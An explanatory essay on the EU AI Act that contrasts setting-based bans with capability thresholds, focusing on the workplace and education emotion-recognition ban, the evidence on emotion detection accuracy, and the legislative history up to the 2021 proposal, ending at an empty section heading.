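# Banning AI uses by setting rather than by capability

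## What a ban on a use is, and what a capability threshold is

The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, forbids a call centre to use software that infers from its employees' voices whether they are angry, but allows it to use the same software on customers. Both examples come from the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the Act's bans. The Commission suggests that spotting angry customers might help employees cope with them. The software must not track the employees' emotions at the same time, according to *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, a legal commentary from Conventus Law.

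The software in the two cases can be identical, down to its accuracy and training data. The law treats the cases differently because of where the practice takes place and whom it affects. This is a setting-based ban, which prohibits a practice only in named settings, in this instance workplaces and education. A capability threshold is a line that lawmakers set by test results, or by a stand-in such as the computing power used in training. The developer of a model above that line faces duties or limits. Whether a model is above the line does not depend on who later uses it or where. The AI Act contains rules of both kinds.

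A "setting" here is closer to a relationship (employer and worker, school and pupil) than to a location, because the Commission explains the limit to work and education by the imbalance of power there. The Commission counts shops, stadiums and museums as workplaces, along with virtual spaces where people carry out tasks for an employer. The angry customer can therefore be in the same workplace as the angry employee without being at work.

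### The tiers of the AI Act

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems into four tiers, mainly by the risk that their use poses. The top tier consists of the prohibited practices listed in Article 5. The second consists of high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet a set of requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU law already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery, or if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting job applications and scoring exams. The third tier has transparency duties, such as labelling synthetic images. The Act imposes no system-specific requirements on the remaining systems, though companies may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

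One technology can fall into several of the Act's tiers. The EU bans emotion recognition, which the Act defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as face or voice, at work and in education, treats it as high-risk elsewhere, and attaches transparency duties to its use. The law therefore covers a call centre that uses emotion recognition on its customers, though only lightly for now. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses until 2 December 2027.

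According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, most systems that escape a prohibition through an exception are classed as high-risk. Conversely, a high-risk system becomes prohibited if somebody uses it in a way that meets every condition of a ban.

The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as users. Free and open-source systems are also generally exempt, but the exemption does not cover prohibited practices.

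### Providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility mainly between two roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. In the opening example, the software company is the provider and the call centre is the deployer. The supervisor who watches the anger scores is neither, because the Commission treats employees acting under an organisation's control as part of it. A call centre that builds the tool for itself holds both roles.

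Providers also define a system's intended purpose, which is the use they say it is for, including the context and conditions of use. Authorities look for it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Much of the Act's sorting of systems into tiers depends on this stated purpose, so providers have some influence over which rules apply to their products.

Most of the Article 5 bans cover three acts: placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it. The first two apply mainly to providers and the third to deployers. If a provider's contract forbids using the software on staff, an employer who does so anyway still breaks the ban, because the European Commission reads "use" to include misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. The Act also binds providers outside the EU that sell into it, as well as providers and deployers abroad where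 people use a system's output inside the EU.

Under a setting-based ban, the deployer knows the setting because it chooses it, but the supplier may not. A company that sells voice analysis to call centres, for example, ships one product and may never learn whether its client uses it to analyse customers or staff.

### The Article 5 list in December 2026

The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus added two more, on sexual images, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, therefore shows ten lettered points. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine practices because the Commission counts the two additions as one.

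| Point | What the EU prohibits | What the ban turns on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Technique, plus harm |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities of age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar distortion and harm | Technique and the kind of victim, plus harm |
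| (ba) | Generating or altering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent (2026) | Output |
| (bb) | Generating or altering child sexual abuse material (2026) | Output |
| (c) | Scoring people over time on behaviour or personality, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to ill-treatment in an unrelated context | Purpose, plus consequence |
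| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Purpose and technique |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | Technique and purpose |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Setting, with a carve-out by purpose |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Purpose (the trait sought) and type of data |
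| (h) | Real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, outside three listed objectives | Actor and setting |

The labels in the last column are simplified, and a lawyer could dispute several of them. One way to test them is to change a single fact and see whether the ban still applies. If the anger detector is used on customers instead of employees, point (f) no longer applies. Point (h) depends on who runs the cameras. The German regulator gives the example of police who set up facial recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. If the mall's owner ran the same cameras for the shops' own ends, point (h) would not apply, though other rules might. Point (h) refers to the "purposes" of law enforcement, but the Act defines law enforcement as what the competent authorities do, or what others do on their behalf, so the test depends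 on who is acting.

Point (d) depends on what the software predicts and from what evidence. According to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a University of Trento summary of the Commission's interpretation, software that forecasts where burglaries may occur generally falls outside the ban because it does not assess any individual. Software that supports a human assessment may also stay lawful if that assessment rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Point (e) bans crawlers that gather every face they find, but not searches for images of one suspect. Purpose matters there too, because the ban generally does not cover face collections that a company uses only to train or test systems that identify nobody.

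Point (c) mentions "contexts" but names no specific setting, and it applies to public bodies and private firms in any sector. It is aimed at mismatches, such as an authority using data from one part of a person's life to penalise them in another. Credit scoring can remain lawful if the data are relevant and the result is proportionate.

The two bans added in 2026 are output bans, which prohibit a kind of content wherever someone produces it. An image generator may draw a nude of an invented adult at home or in an office, but a nude of a real, identifiable person made without that person's consent falls within point (ba). For providers, the legislators added a further test, based partly on what a system can produce and what safeguards it has.

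So only two of the ten prohibitions name a kind of place, and point (h) combines the place with an actor. The emotion-recognition ban is the clearest example on the list of a ban based on setting. It fits poorly with the Commission's general account of Article 5, that the listed practices violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". If inferring a person's anger from their voice were wrong by nature, customers would deserve the same protection as employees. The ban makes more sense on the narrower ground the Commission gives for it, that the practice does harm in combination with one party's power over the other.

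The conditions in each of these bans are cumulative, so a practice is unlawful under Article 5 only if it meets every one. Each condition that legislators add gives companies another way to stay outside the ban. Whether a practice meets the conditions is assessed case by case. The Commission's guidelines on this are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the guidelines published in February 2025 do not cover the two newest bans.

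### General-purpose models and the compute line

The Act's tiers suit software with a specific use. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Act at first aimed only at AI with a limited number of purposes, such as recruitment or biometric identification. After large language models became popular in late 2022, the EU felt pressure to include them. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems, so it does not yet have a specific use that would place it in a tier.

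Legislators therefore gave such models a separate track, based on a distinction between a model and a system. The model is the trained component, and the system is the finished product, which adds an interface and whatever else people need to use it. In a 2024 example from Hermanns and colleagues, GPT-4 was the model and ChatGPT was a system built around it. Duties on the general-purpose track begin when a developer places the model on the EU market, whether by download or through a programming interface.

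This track contains the Act's capability threshold. The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises whenever the leading models improve, and it is hard to tell from a single model whether that model meets it. The Act therefore uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand processors, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would take about twelve days to perform that many. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its developer must, among other things, assess and reduce the risks it poses at scale.

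A system can fall under one kind of rule without falling under the other. An employer who uses a small program to recognise anger in employees' voices breaches Article 5, even if the program took very little computing to train. A model trained with a hundred times the threshold amount of computing breaks no prohibition by its size alone. Both kinds of rule can also apply to one product, since a company may build a workplace tool on a very capable model. Hermanns and colleagues observe that the Act classifies systems built on general-purpose models partly by what they are able to do and partly by the objectives their provider has defined, which may be narrower. They find it unclear under which conditions some of the Act's provisions apply to systems that can serve many purposes, including prohibited ones.

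### How an EU law is made

The AI Act and its 2026 amendments both went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, whose members citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, then each work out a position on it. The Council's opening position is called its negotiating mandate. Representatives of all three institutions next meet in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which they agree on a common text. Parliament and the Council must both approve that text before it can become law. The finished regulation consists of binding articles preceded by recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons and help courts and officials interpret the articles.

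A prohibition need not come from the Commission. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not include the ban on non-consensual intimate images, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council added a ban to its March 2026 mandate, aimed at "nudifier" apps and child sexual abuse material, and Parliament wrote an equivalent one centred on non-consensual intimate content. The negotiated text spells out the conditions in more detail than either position had. The Council approved it on 29 June 2026 and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, a little over eight months after the Commission's proposal.

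## Making the case for a ban: does emotion recognition work, and what does it do to people?

In Recital 44 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators gave two grounds for banning emotion recognition at work and in education. The first is that software infers emotions badly. The legislators had "serious concerns" about the science behind such systems because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express them in the same way. The second is the imbalance of power in these settings, which, combined with such an intrusive technology, could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups.

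### Where each ground leads

If software cannot tell what people feel, the setting hardly matters. A call centre that scores its customers' anger gets results as poor as it would get by scoring its staff. The ban's exception for medical uses also looks odd, since there is no obvious reason why a detector that fails to recognise distress in an office would succeed in a clinic. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, accepted this consequence and argued for a ban "in all contexts" in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), a submission to the Dutch data protection authority.

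Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, lists emotion recognition as a common example of "Impossible AI", meaning systems for tasks that no AI could ever perform. Sharma uses the label provisionally and does not call for banning everything it covers, but advises campaigners to argue first that such systems cannot work. Campaigners who emphasize a technology's power may end up advertising it.

The imbalance of power is an argument for a narrower ban. A customer who dislikes voice analysis can hang up, but an employee who objects may have to find another job. That is a reason to give employees stronger protection than customers. Many other relationships, however, are just as unequal. Travellers at passport control and suspects in police interviews have less room to refuse than most employees. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) describes iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded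 research project that analysed travellers' tiny gestures for signs of lying. It adds that ethnic minorities and historically marginalised groups may find border checks more stressful than other travellers do, so emotion data could count against them.

The Act nevertheless leaves police and border use out of this ban, and neither ground in the recital explains why. A defender could answer that the state's interest in security outweighs an employer's interest in staff morale, but this assumes that the software detects something, and the scientific ground for the ban is that it doesn't. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, took nearly the opposite position to the EU's. Sharma reports that in 2021 it recommended that the US ban the technology in federal law enforcement, but stopped short of an outright ban because other uses might prove valuable.

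A more charitable reading combines the two grounds into one argument, that errors do more damage where people cannot contest them. A customer whom the software wrongly scores as angry gets an unusually careful greeting, while an employee with the same wrong score may get a bad appraisal. This is the best defence of limiting the ban to certain settings, although the same argument applies at borders. It makes the case for a ban depend on how often the software is wrong and what happens to the people it scores.

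### From feelings to faces

The review that critics of the technology cite most, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), is now seven years old. It examined the common belief that a person's face reveals anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. It assessed whether people consistently make the expected face when they feel the emotion (reliability), whether they make it only then (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across studies and populations (generalisability). The same three terms appear in Recital 44's list of the technology's shortcomings.

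Their central numbers come from a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, which pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. In most of these studies, researchers exposed people to something that provokes an emotion and recorded how their faces moved. The average correlation between the expected facial movement and a measure of the emotion was .32, which means that one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The expected face appeared in only about 19% of emotional episodes, so someone who looked for scowls to find angry people would miss most of them.

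The opposite error, reading a scowl as anger when the person is not angry, is harder to assess because most published studies do not report false positives. Barrett and colleagues instead cite individual cases. In one, researchers filmed 55 winning judo fighters and saw only eight produce the eye-wrinkling smile that psychologists had long taken as the mark of real happiness, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but that what a given movement means depends heavily on context.

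Earlier research had seemed to show something much stronger. Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, traces the difference to method. In the most recent major meta-analysis of how people recognise emotions, 95% of the studies had asked participants to match a face to an option from a short list. Western participants chose the expected answer about 85% of the time. Without the list, answers vary widely, and people may see sadness, concentration or hunger in a scowl. The 85% figure measures how well people match posed pictures to a few given words. Many developers have used similar pictures to build their software. According to *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025), most databases of facial expressions contain expressions made on request, so software trained on them may work less well on spontaneous ones.

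Tests of commercial software fit this account. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites a validation study of AFFDEX, a facial analysis package. AFFDEX judged whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant with 73% accuracy on pictures of textbook expressions and 55% on video of moving faces.

In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (June 2026), Choi, Jung and colleagues showed 148 Korean adults video clips meant to cause joy, anxiety or sadness. A webcam recorded their faces, the iMotions software scored the expressions, and the participants rated what they had felt. Participants reported the intended emotions strongly, but the rank correlation between their ratings and the software's scores was .43 for joy, .28 for anxiety and a statistically insignificant .14 for sadness. The software was fairly good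 at describing faces, since its scores agreed closely with a human rater's on joy (.94, where 1 is full agreement) and moderately on other expressions (around .70). Much of the mismatch therefore arose because people's faces did not fully show what they felt, which a better camera cannot fix.

Averaged over the whole group, the software did distinguish joyful clips from sad and anxious ones, so it may be useful to someone testing a film. The study may also understate how well the software works in conversation, because people may show less emotion when they watch clips alone. But Choi and colleagues excluded seven participants with implausibly high scores, after finding that eyebrow shape or makeup could make the software register sadness and that naturally large eyes could make it register fear. An employer would be scoring such people every day, so the study may overstate how well the software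 would work in a workplace.

Other results are more favourable. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships* compared people's own ratings with those of FaceReader, another commercial package, and reports a correlation for valence of .87 in one group of participants and .46 in another. In the first group, the correlations were .60 for anger and .55 for sadness. FaceReader's measure of arousal, the intensity of an emotion, did not match what people reported in either group. The gap between .46 and .87 with the same software is a reason for caution, because an employer will not know which group its staff resemble.

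*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) bears on the claim that such systems make people safer. The researchers put 24 people through automated drives and analysed their faces in the condition that caused the most discomfort, a dynamic driving style with a pedestrian crossing. The software classified 15 of the 24 faces as neutral throughout. The researchers checked the footage and found no visible reaction that the software had missed. Some users of these tools therefore claim less for them. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* uses facial analysis to record how a face changes, but not to infer what the person feels.

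### Voice, video and text

Multimodal language models, which process sound and video as well as text, can rate emotions without task-specific training. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Licht (2025) asked several of them, including Google's Gemini Flash and the open-weight Qwen Omni, to rate the intensity of speakers' emotions. On recordings of actors who spoke one of two set sentences, the best model's scores correlated at .72 with average human ratings, or .83 when Licht adjusted for noise in those ratings. On speeches from the Canadian House of Commons, the best result was .46, or .50 with the same adjustment. Masking the background and filtering out noise did not systematically improve the results.

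Licht also looked for gender bias. In each of the two collections, all but one of the models rated women as more aroused, relative to men, than human raters did. The difference reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the actors and was smaller for the politicians. Licht tested models available in January 2026, and newer ones may well narrow the gap between their results for actors and for politicians. Even a perfect score would mean only that a model agreed with human observers, who also do not know what the speaker felt.

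The observers also don't agree much with each other. *Beyond Text* (2026) reports how consistently people labelled IEMOCAP, a standard collection of recorded dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, they reached .28 for categories such as anger or sadness and .68 for valence (how positive or negative the emotion is). People can often tell that a speaker feels bad, but are much less consistent about whether the speaker is angry, sad or frustrated, which is what a manager would want to know.

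Text raises the same difficulty. Many lines of dialogue have no clear agreed emotion, according to *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026). When any label a human had given counted as correct, language models often chose the same one, with agreement of 59% to 69% depending on the dataset. But they agreed mostly on neutral and positive emotions and still struggled with the rarer ones, which are what employers buy the product to detect.

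In an older study reported in *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026), Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's personality traits from their old Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with the people's own questionnaire answers at .29 on average, and at .22 to .33 for individual traits. The study tested lasting traits rather than passing emotions, and today's models are far more capable. But it suggests that an employer who gave up cameras and microphones could still obtain weak, better-than-chance scores of workers' psychology from their writing. The EU's ban on inferring emotions from biometric data does not cover this.

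### What a flag is worth

A hypothetical example shows the effect of errors on a workforce more directly than weak correlations can. Suppose an employer runs a distress detector on 1,000 workers, 50 of whom (5%) are distressed. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 40 of the distressed workers and misses 10. Its specificity is also 80%, so it clears 760 of the other 950 workers and wrongly flags 190. The manager receives a list of 230 people, about 83% of whom are not distressed, even though the seller could truthfully advertise that the detector is right about 80% of the workforce.

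The cause is the low base rate, the share of people who are distressed to begin with. In general:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Raising both sensitivity and specificity to 95% would still leave half the flags wrong. Using the detector where distress is more common can help more than improving the software. If half of a clinic's patients were distressed, four in five of the original detector's flags there would be correct.

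Poor accuracy therefore counts more against some uses than others, contrary to the simple version of the scientific argument. A result that is nearly worthless for screening a whole workforce may help a doctor who already has reason to worry about a patient. This gives the medical exception some statistical support, provided that doctors use the tool only on such patients. An employer who screens everybody still gets the same 230 names, even if it calls the screening a health measure.

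Continuous monitoring makes matters worse. If the detector ran once a day and its errors were independent, a worker who was not distressed would have a 67% chance of at least one false flag in a five-day week. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the detector classifies someone as sad on Monday because of the shape of their eyebrows, it will probably do the same on Tuesday, so the same people will be falsely flagged repeatedly. Buyers can seldom calculate these odds for a real product because researchers so often leave out the false-positive rate.

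### What happens to workers and students

Emotion recognition is widely used, though estimates depend on how it is defined. University of Michigan's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024) reports that more than half of large US employers use it, in industries including call centres, banking and nursing. Its definition includes analysis of text and of how people use their computers, so the figure covers much that the EU does not ban. Noura Howell, a researcher at Georgia Tech (2025), has said that the technology quietly shapes decisions in hiring and education, and that most people do not know it exists. This lack of awareness also makes research harder, because rejected applicants who never learned of the software cannot tell researchers about it.

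Interviews give the fullest account of how monitoring might hurt workers. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers for *Emotion AI at Work* (2023). The workers saw inferences about their emotions as a violation of privacy and a way to enforce emotional labour, the work of displaying the feelings an employer wants. For example, software now checks that a worker who is sad still smiles. A poster by Roemmich and colleagues about the same interviews also lists damage to reputation, relationships and autonomy, along with burdens that differ by gender and race. Fifteen interviews can reveal harms that a researcher had not thought to ask about, but they are too few to show how common those harms are.

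Surveys reach more people but mostly measure attitudes. Nazanin Andalibi, one of the researchers on the interview study, later surveyed the US public with a colleague and found discomfort with the technology across several contexts, according to University of Michigan's *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI*. Earlier research cited in *Good Intentions, Bad Inventions* (2022) found that workers were most accepting of technologies aimed at workplace safety. They were least accepting of unobtrusive, continuous stress detection, which an employer might present as a kindness to staff. The EU's safety exception roughly follows these preferences.

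The evidence from schools is mostly reports of individual deployments, many of which EPIC gathered for its submission. Some classrooms in China had cameras that photographed pupils every second and sorted them into states such as "focused" and "distracted". One Chinese firm combined emotion recognition with marks to assign pupils to types, including a "falsely earnest type" who listens attentively and gets bad grades. In 2017 a Paris business school used similar software in online classes and notified both the student and the professor when the student's attention seemed to drop. Schools in the US have installed microphones meant to detect aggression. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica tested one such detector, which its developers had trained in a Dutch pub district, and found that cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off.

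These cases show that schools bought such systems and how the systems can fail. EPIC picked them to support a ban, so they are weak evidence about the typical deployment. Some are also borderline examples of emotion recognition. EPIC includes software that monitors online exams for cheating, which may track head movements without inferring any feeling.

Audits for bias compare a system's output across groups. EPIC cites research in which systems linked Black people's faces to negative emotions more often than white people's, even when the expressions were identical, which is strong evidence that the software treats the groups unequally. When the expressions vary, the cause of a difference is harder to identify. People who judged Licht's recordings of actors rated the women's emotions as more intense than the men's, and Licht could not tell whether the women had performed more intensely or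 the raters were biased. A model that widens this gap would be exaggerating a real difference in the first case and adding to the raters' bias in the second.

The evidence from interviews and audits does not show how many people lost a job, a promotion or a place on a course because of an emotion score. To find out, researchers would need employers' records, and preferably a comparison with similar workplaces that did not use the software. The case on harm therefore rests on risk. Legislators often act on risk, but it is a weaker basis for an outright ban than measured harm would be.

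### The case for the technology

Michel Valstar, chief executive of BlueSkeye, a spin-off from the University of Nottingham, has objected that the ban covers harmless uses. His example, in Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU’s AI Act on emotion AI*, is software that trains doctors to be more empathetic or improve their bedside manner. Valstar has a commercial interest, but his example is a good one. The trainee is at work or in education, so there is an imbalance of power, but it does little damage if only the trainee sees the feedback. A ban based on setting would treat this the same as a hospital ranking its doctors by warmth, unless its drafters add a condition about who sees the score and what they do with it.

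Others expect benefits for patients. In *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026) describe AI as a quick and objective way to assess emotions in health care, but acknowledge that evidence for using it in practice is still limited. In their pilot study, they asked healthy people to make positive, negative and neutral faces. This tests whether the software recognises a requested expression, which is quite different from recognising how a stroke patient feels.

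The scientific pessimism has its critics too. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the 2019 review, also presents an accompanying article by Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner, who argue that a model based on six emotions and the face alone is too simple. They say people express more than 20 emotions through the voice and body as well as the face, and that large-scale machine learning could map them. They grant that expression varies with culture and situation, but think richer data can capture that variation. Barrett holds instead that a signal has no emotional meaning apart from its context. If Cowen and colleagues are right, the claim that emotion recognition is "impossible" will eventually prove wrong.

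Another objection is that the software could be inaccurate and still be no worse than a human supervisor. Barrett and colleagues found that people do not reliably infer emotions from faces either, and no law stops a supervisor from deciding that an employee looks sulky. This objection has some merit, but a supervisor misjudges some people some of the time, knows something of the circumstances, and can hear an explanation. Software makes the same mistake about everyone with similar features, at every site that uses it, and produces a score that looks like a measurement.

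### If the detector worked

If Cowen and colleagues are right and someone builds an accurate detector, the ban would still apply, because it covers detectors whether or not they are accurate. But the legislators would have lost one of their two grounds for it and would need to show that the other is enough.

Horiuchi distinguishes the harm done by an inaccurate inference from the harm done when somebody exploits an accurate one coercively, and making the inference more accurate fixes only the first. The workers in the University of Michigan's article feared "being watched – and misunderstood", and a perfect detector would relieve them only of being misunderstood. EPIC likewise argues that the product harms privacy and autonomy whether or not it works. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a summary of a research project, reports that people found even accurate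 inferences uncomfortable and a threat to their agency.

An employer who wants to enforce smiling only needs software that recognises a smile, whether or not the worker is happy. The software in Choi and colleagues' study could already do this, matching a human rater almost perfectly on joyful expressions. Emotional labour of the kind that Roemmich and colleagues describe is therefore a present harm that doesn't depend on the software being inaccurate, and better science would extend it from workers' expressions to their feelings. A worker who is furious with a customer can now keep the job by staying polite, but that might not be enough if software could detect the anger. Whether the Act covers software that only registers a smile depends on how its definition of emotion is worded.

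Greater accuracy would also increase the benefits. In the illustrative workforce, a perfect detector would list exactly the 50 people who are distressed. An occupational physician bound by confidentiality might use that list to prevent a suicide, while a manager planning redundancies could use it to decide whom to dismiss. The imbalance of power justifies keeping the list from the manager however accurate the detector is, but it does not obviously justify keeping it from the physician. As the technology improved, the case for the ban would therefore depend increasingly on how well its medical and safety exception was drafted.

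The recitals of such a ban can justify it by the technology's poor accuracy or by the imbalance of power between those who use it and those subjected to it. The accuracy argument is easier to make today because legislators can check the figures, but vendors can ask for repeal as soon as their products score well. The power argument would still apply if the products became accurate, but it requires legislators to explain why a call-centre worker deserves protection that they deny to an asylum seeker at the border.

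## Getting a practice onto the list: from the 2019 expert group to Parliament's 2023 vote

In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise it on strategy. The group began with voluntary ethics guidelines and asked two of its 52 members to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. The two were the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, which relies largely on interviews with Metzinger, they ran several workshops and drew up a list. It included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Emotion recognition is not among the examples Metzinger gave.

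Members from industry then pressed the group to delete the term. In *AI at the service of society*, slides for a European Parliament event that March, Metzinger (2019) reported that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The final guidelines, published in April, instead ask developers to weigh tensions between ethical principles and document the trade-offs. They also discuss "critical concerns" without prohibiting the practices involved. According to Biometric Update's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by European Commission*, these concerns include the involuntary identification of people from biometric data, with lie detection as one example.

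Metzinger was describing the defeat of his own draft, so his account may be one-sided. But Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told Klöver and Fanta much the same. She said the head of the lobby association DigitalEurope, who declined to comment, had made sure the words "red lines" were removed. Counts of the group's industry members differ. Metzinger listed 23 from companies, Klöver and Fanta reached 26 by adding lobby associations, and a later academic critique put industry's share at two-thirds.

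The guidelines were not binding, so the deletion had no immediate effect on any product, but it left the Commission without an agreed list of unacceptable uses when it began to consider legislation. In an April 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger wrote that realistically only the next Commission, due to start work after that summer, could now draw red lines.

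The group partly changed course within three months. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* records that the group's second report, in June 2019, recommended a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. (Three members of the group had founded ALLAI.) The report also opposed "unjustified" physical or mental tracking of people. Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* notes that this might cover software that identifies emotions in a voice, which companies were already using to track employees' productivity. But the wording still allowed employers to argue that their tracking was justified.

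### The facial-recognition moratorium

The next attempt at a ban concerned a single technology. In January 2020, a draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI, a consultation document setting out options for legislation, leaked to the press. Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* quotes the passage that attracted attention, which suggested a temporary, setting-based ban. Public and private bodies would be barred from using facial recognition in public spaces for perhaps three to five years while researchers worked out how to assess and manage its effects.

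The version that the Commission published on 19 February 2020 contained no moratorium. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) linked the change to objections that stakeholders raised after the leak. Those objections may have mattered less than the timing suggests, because the Commission was already leaning against a moratorium before the leak. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission unveils bold European approach to AI regulation*, the Commission had warned in the leaked draft that a ban might hamper the technology's development, and had preferred to rely for the time being on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

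Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reports that Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, promised a broad debate on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify facial recognition. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

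The White Paper proposed stricter rules for "high-risk" AI, but an application would generally count as high-risk only if both its sector, such as health care or transport, and its particular use were risky. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body that represents organised civil society, objected that this test would miss harmful uses. In *Artificial Intelligence*, it gave the example of political advertising on Facebook. Advertising is a low-risk sector and sorting a news feed looks like a low-risk use, yet together they can influence an election.

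In the same response, adopted in July 2020, the EESC called for a ban on the widespread use of biometric recognition to track, assess or categorise people's behaviour or emotions. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the response and had contributed to the expert group's second report, said there was "no scientific evidence whatsoever" that anyone could discern feelings from biometrics. That was too strong, because the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues had found weak links between faces and feelings. But emotion recognition was now on an EU body's list of practices to prohibit, and the reason given for banning it applied to every setting.

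### Four prohibitions in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Article 5 of the proposal contained four prohibitions, which were early versions of the final Act's bans on subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, social scoring and real-time biometric identification by the police. The first two applied only where the practice caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and the ban on scoring applied only to public authorities and those acting for them.

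The restriction on facial recognition had therefore come back as a ban on police use, with exceptions for searching for victims, preventing imminent threats and finding suspects in serious crimes. It left out the private actors whom the leaked moratorium would have covered.

The Commission's proposal covered emotion recognition, but not in Article 5. It defined the term in nearly the same words as the final Act. Anyone using such a system professionally would have to inform the people exposed to it. The proposal also classed systems for police and migration authorities as high-risk, under an Annex III entry that covered polygraphs and similar tools. Providers of these systems would have to manage risks, document the systems and provide for human oversight, but they could check their own compliance.

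Under these rules, a call centre that measured its employees' anger would have had to tell them. It could then have continued unless the software fell under another high-risk heading or broke another law. Telling employees does little for those who cannot afford to leave. In *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023) criticised the arrangement from the opposite direction, asking why the Commission seemed to trust private companies more than the police, who faced heavier requirements.

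The proposal made it hard to move a practice from one tier to another later. It let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list by itself, within the areas already listed, but gave it no similar power over Article 5. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, asked for criteria for prohibited practices and a mechanism for updating them in its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Without such a mechanism, campaigners who wanted a new ban had to persuade Parliament or the Council to write it into the law.

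### The case for a longer list

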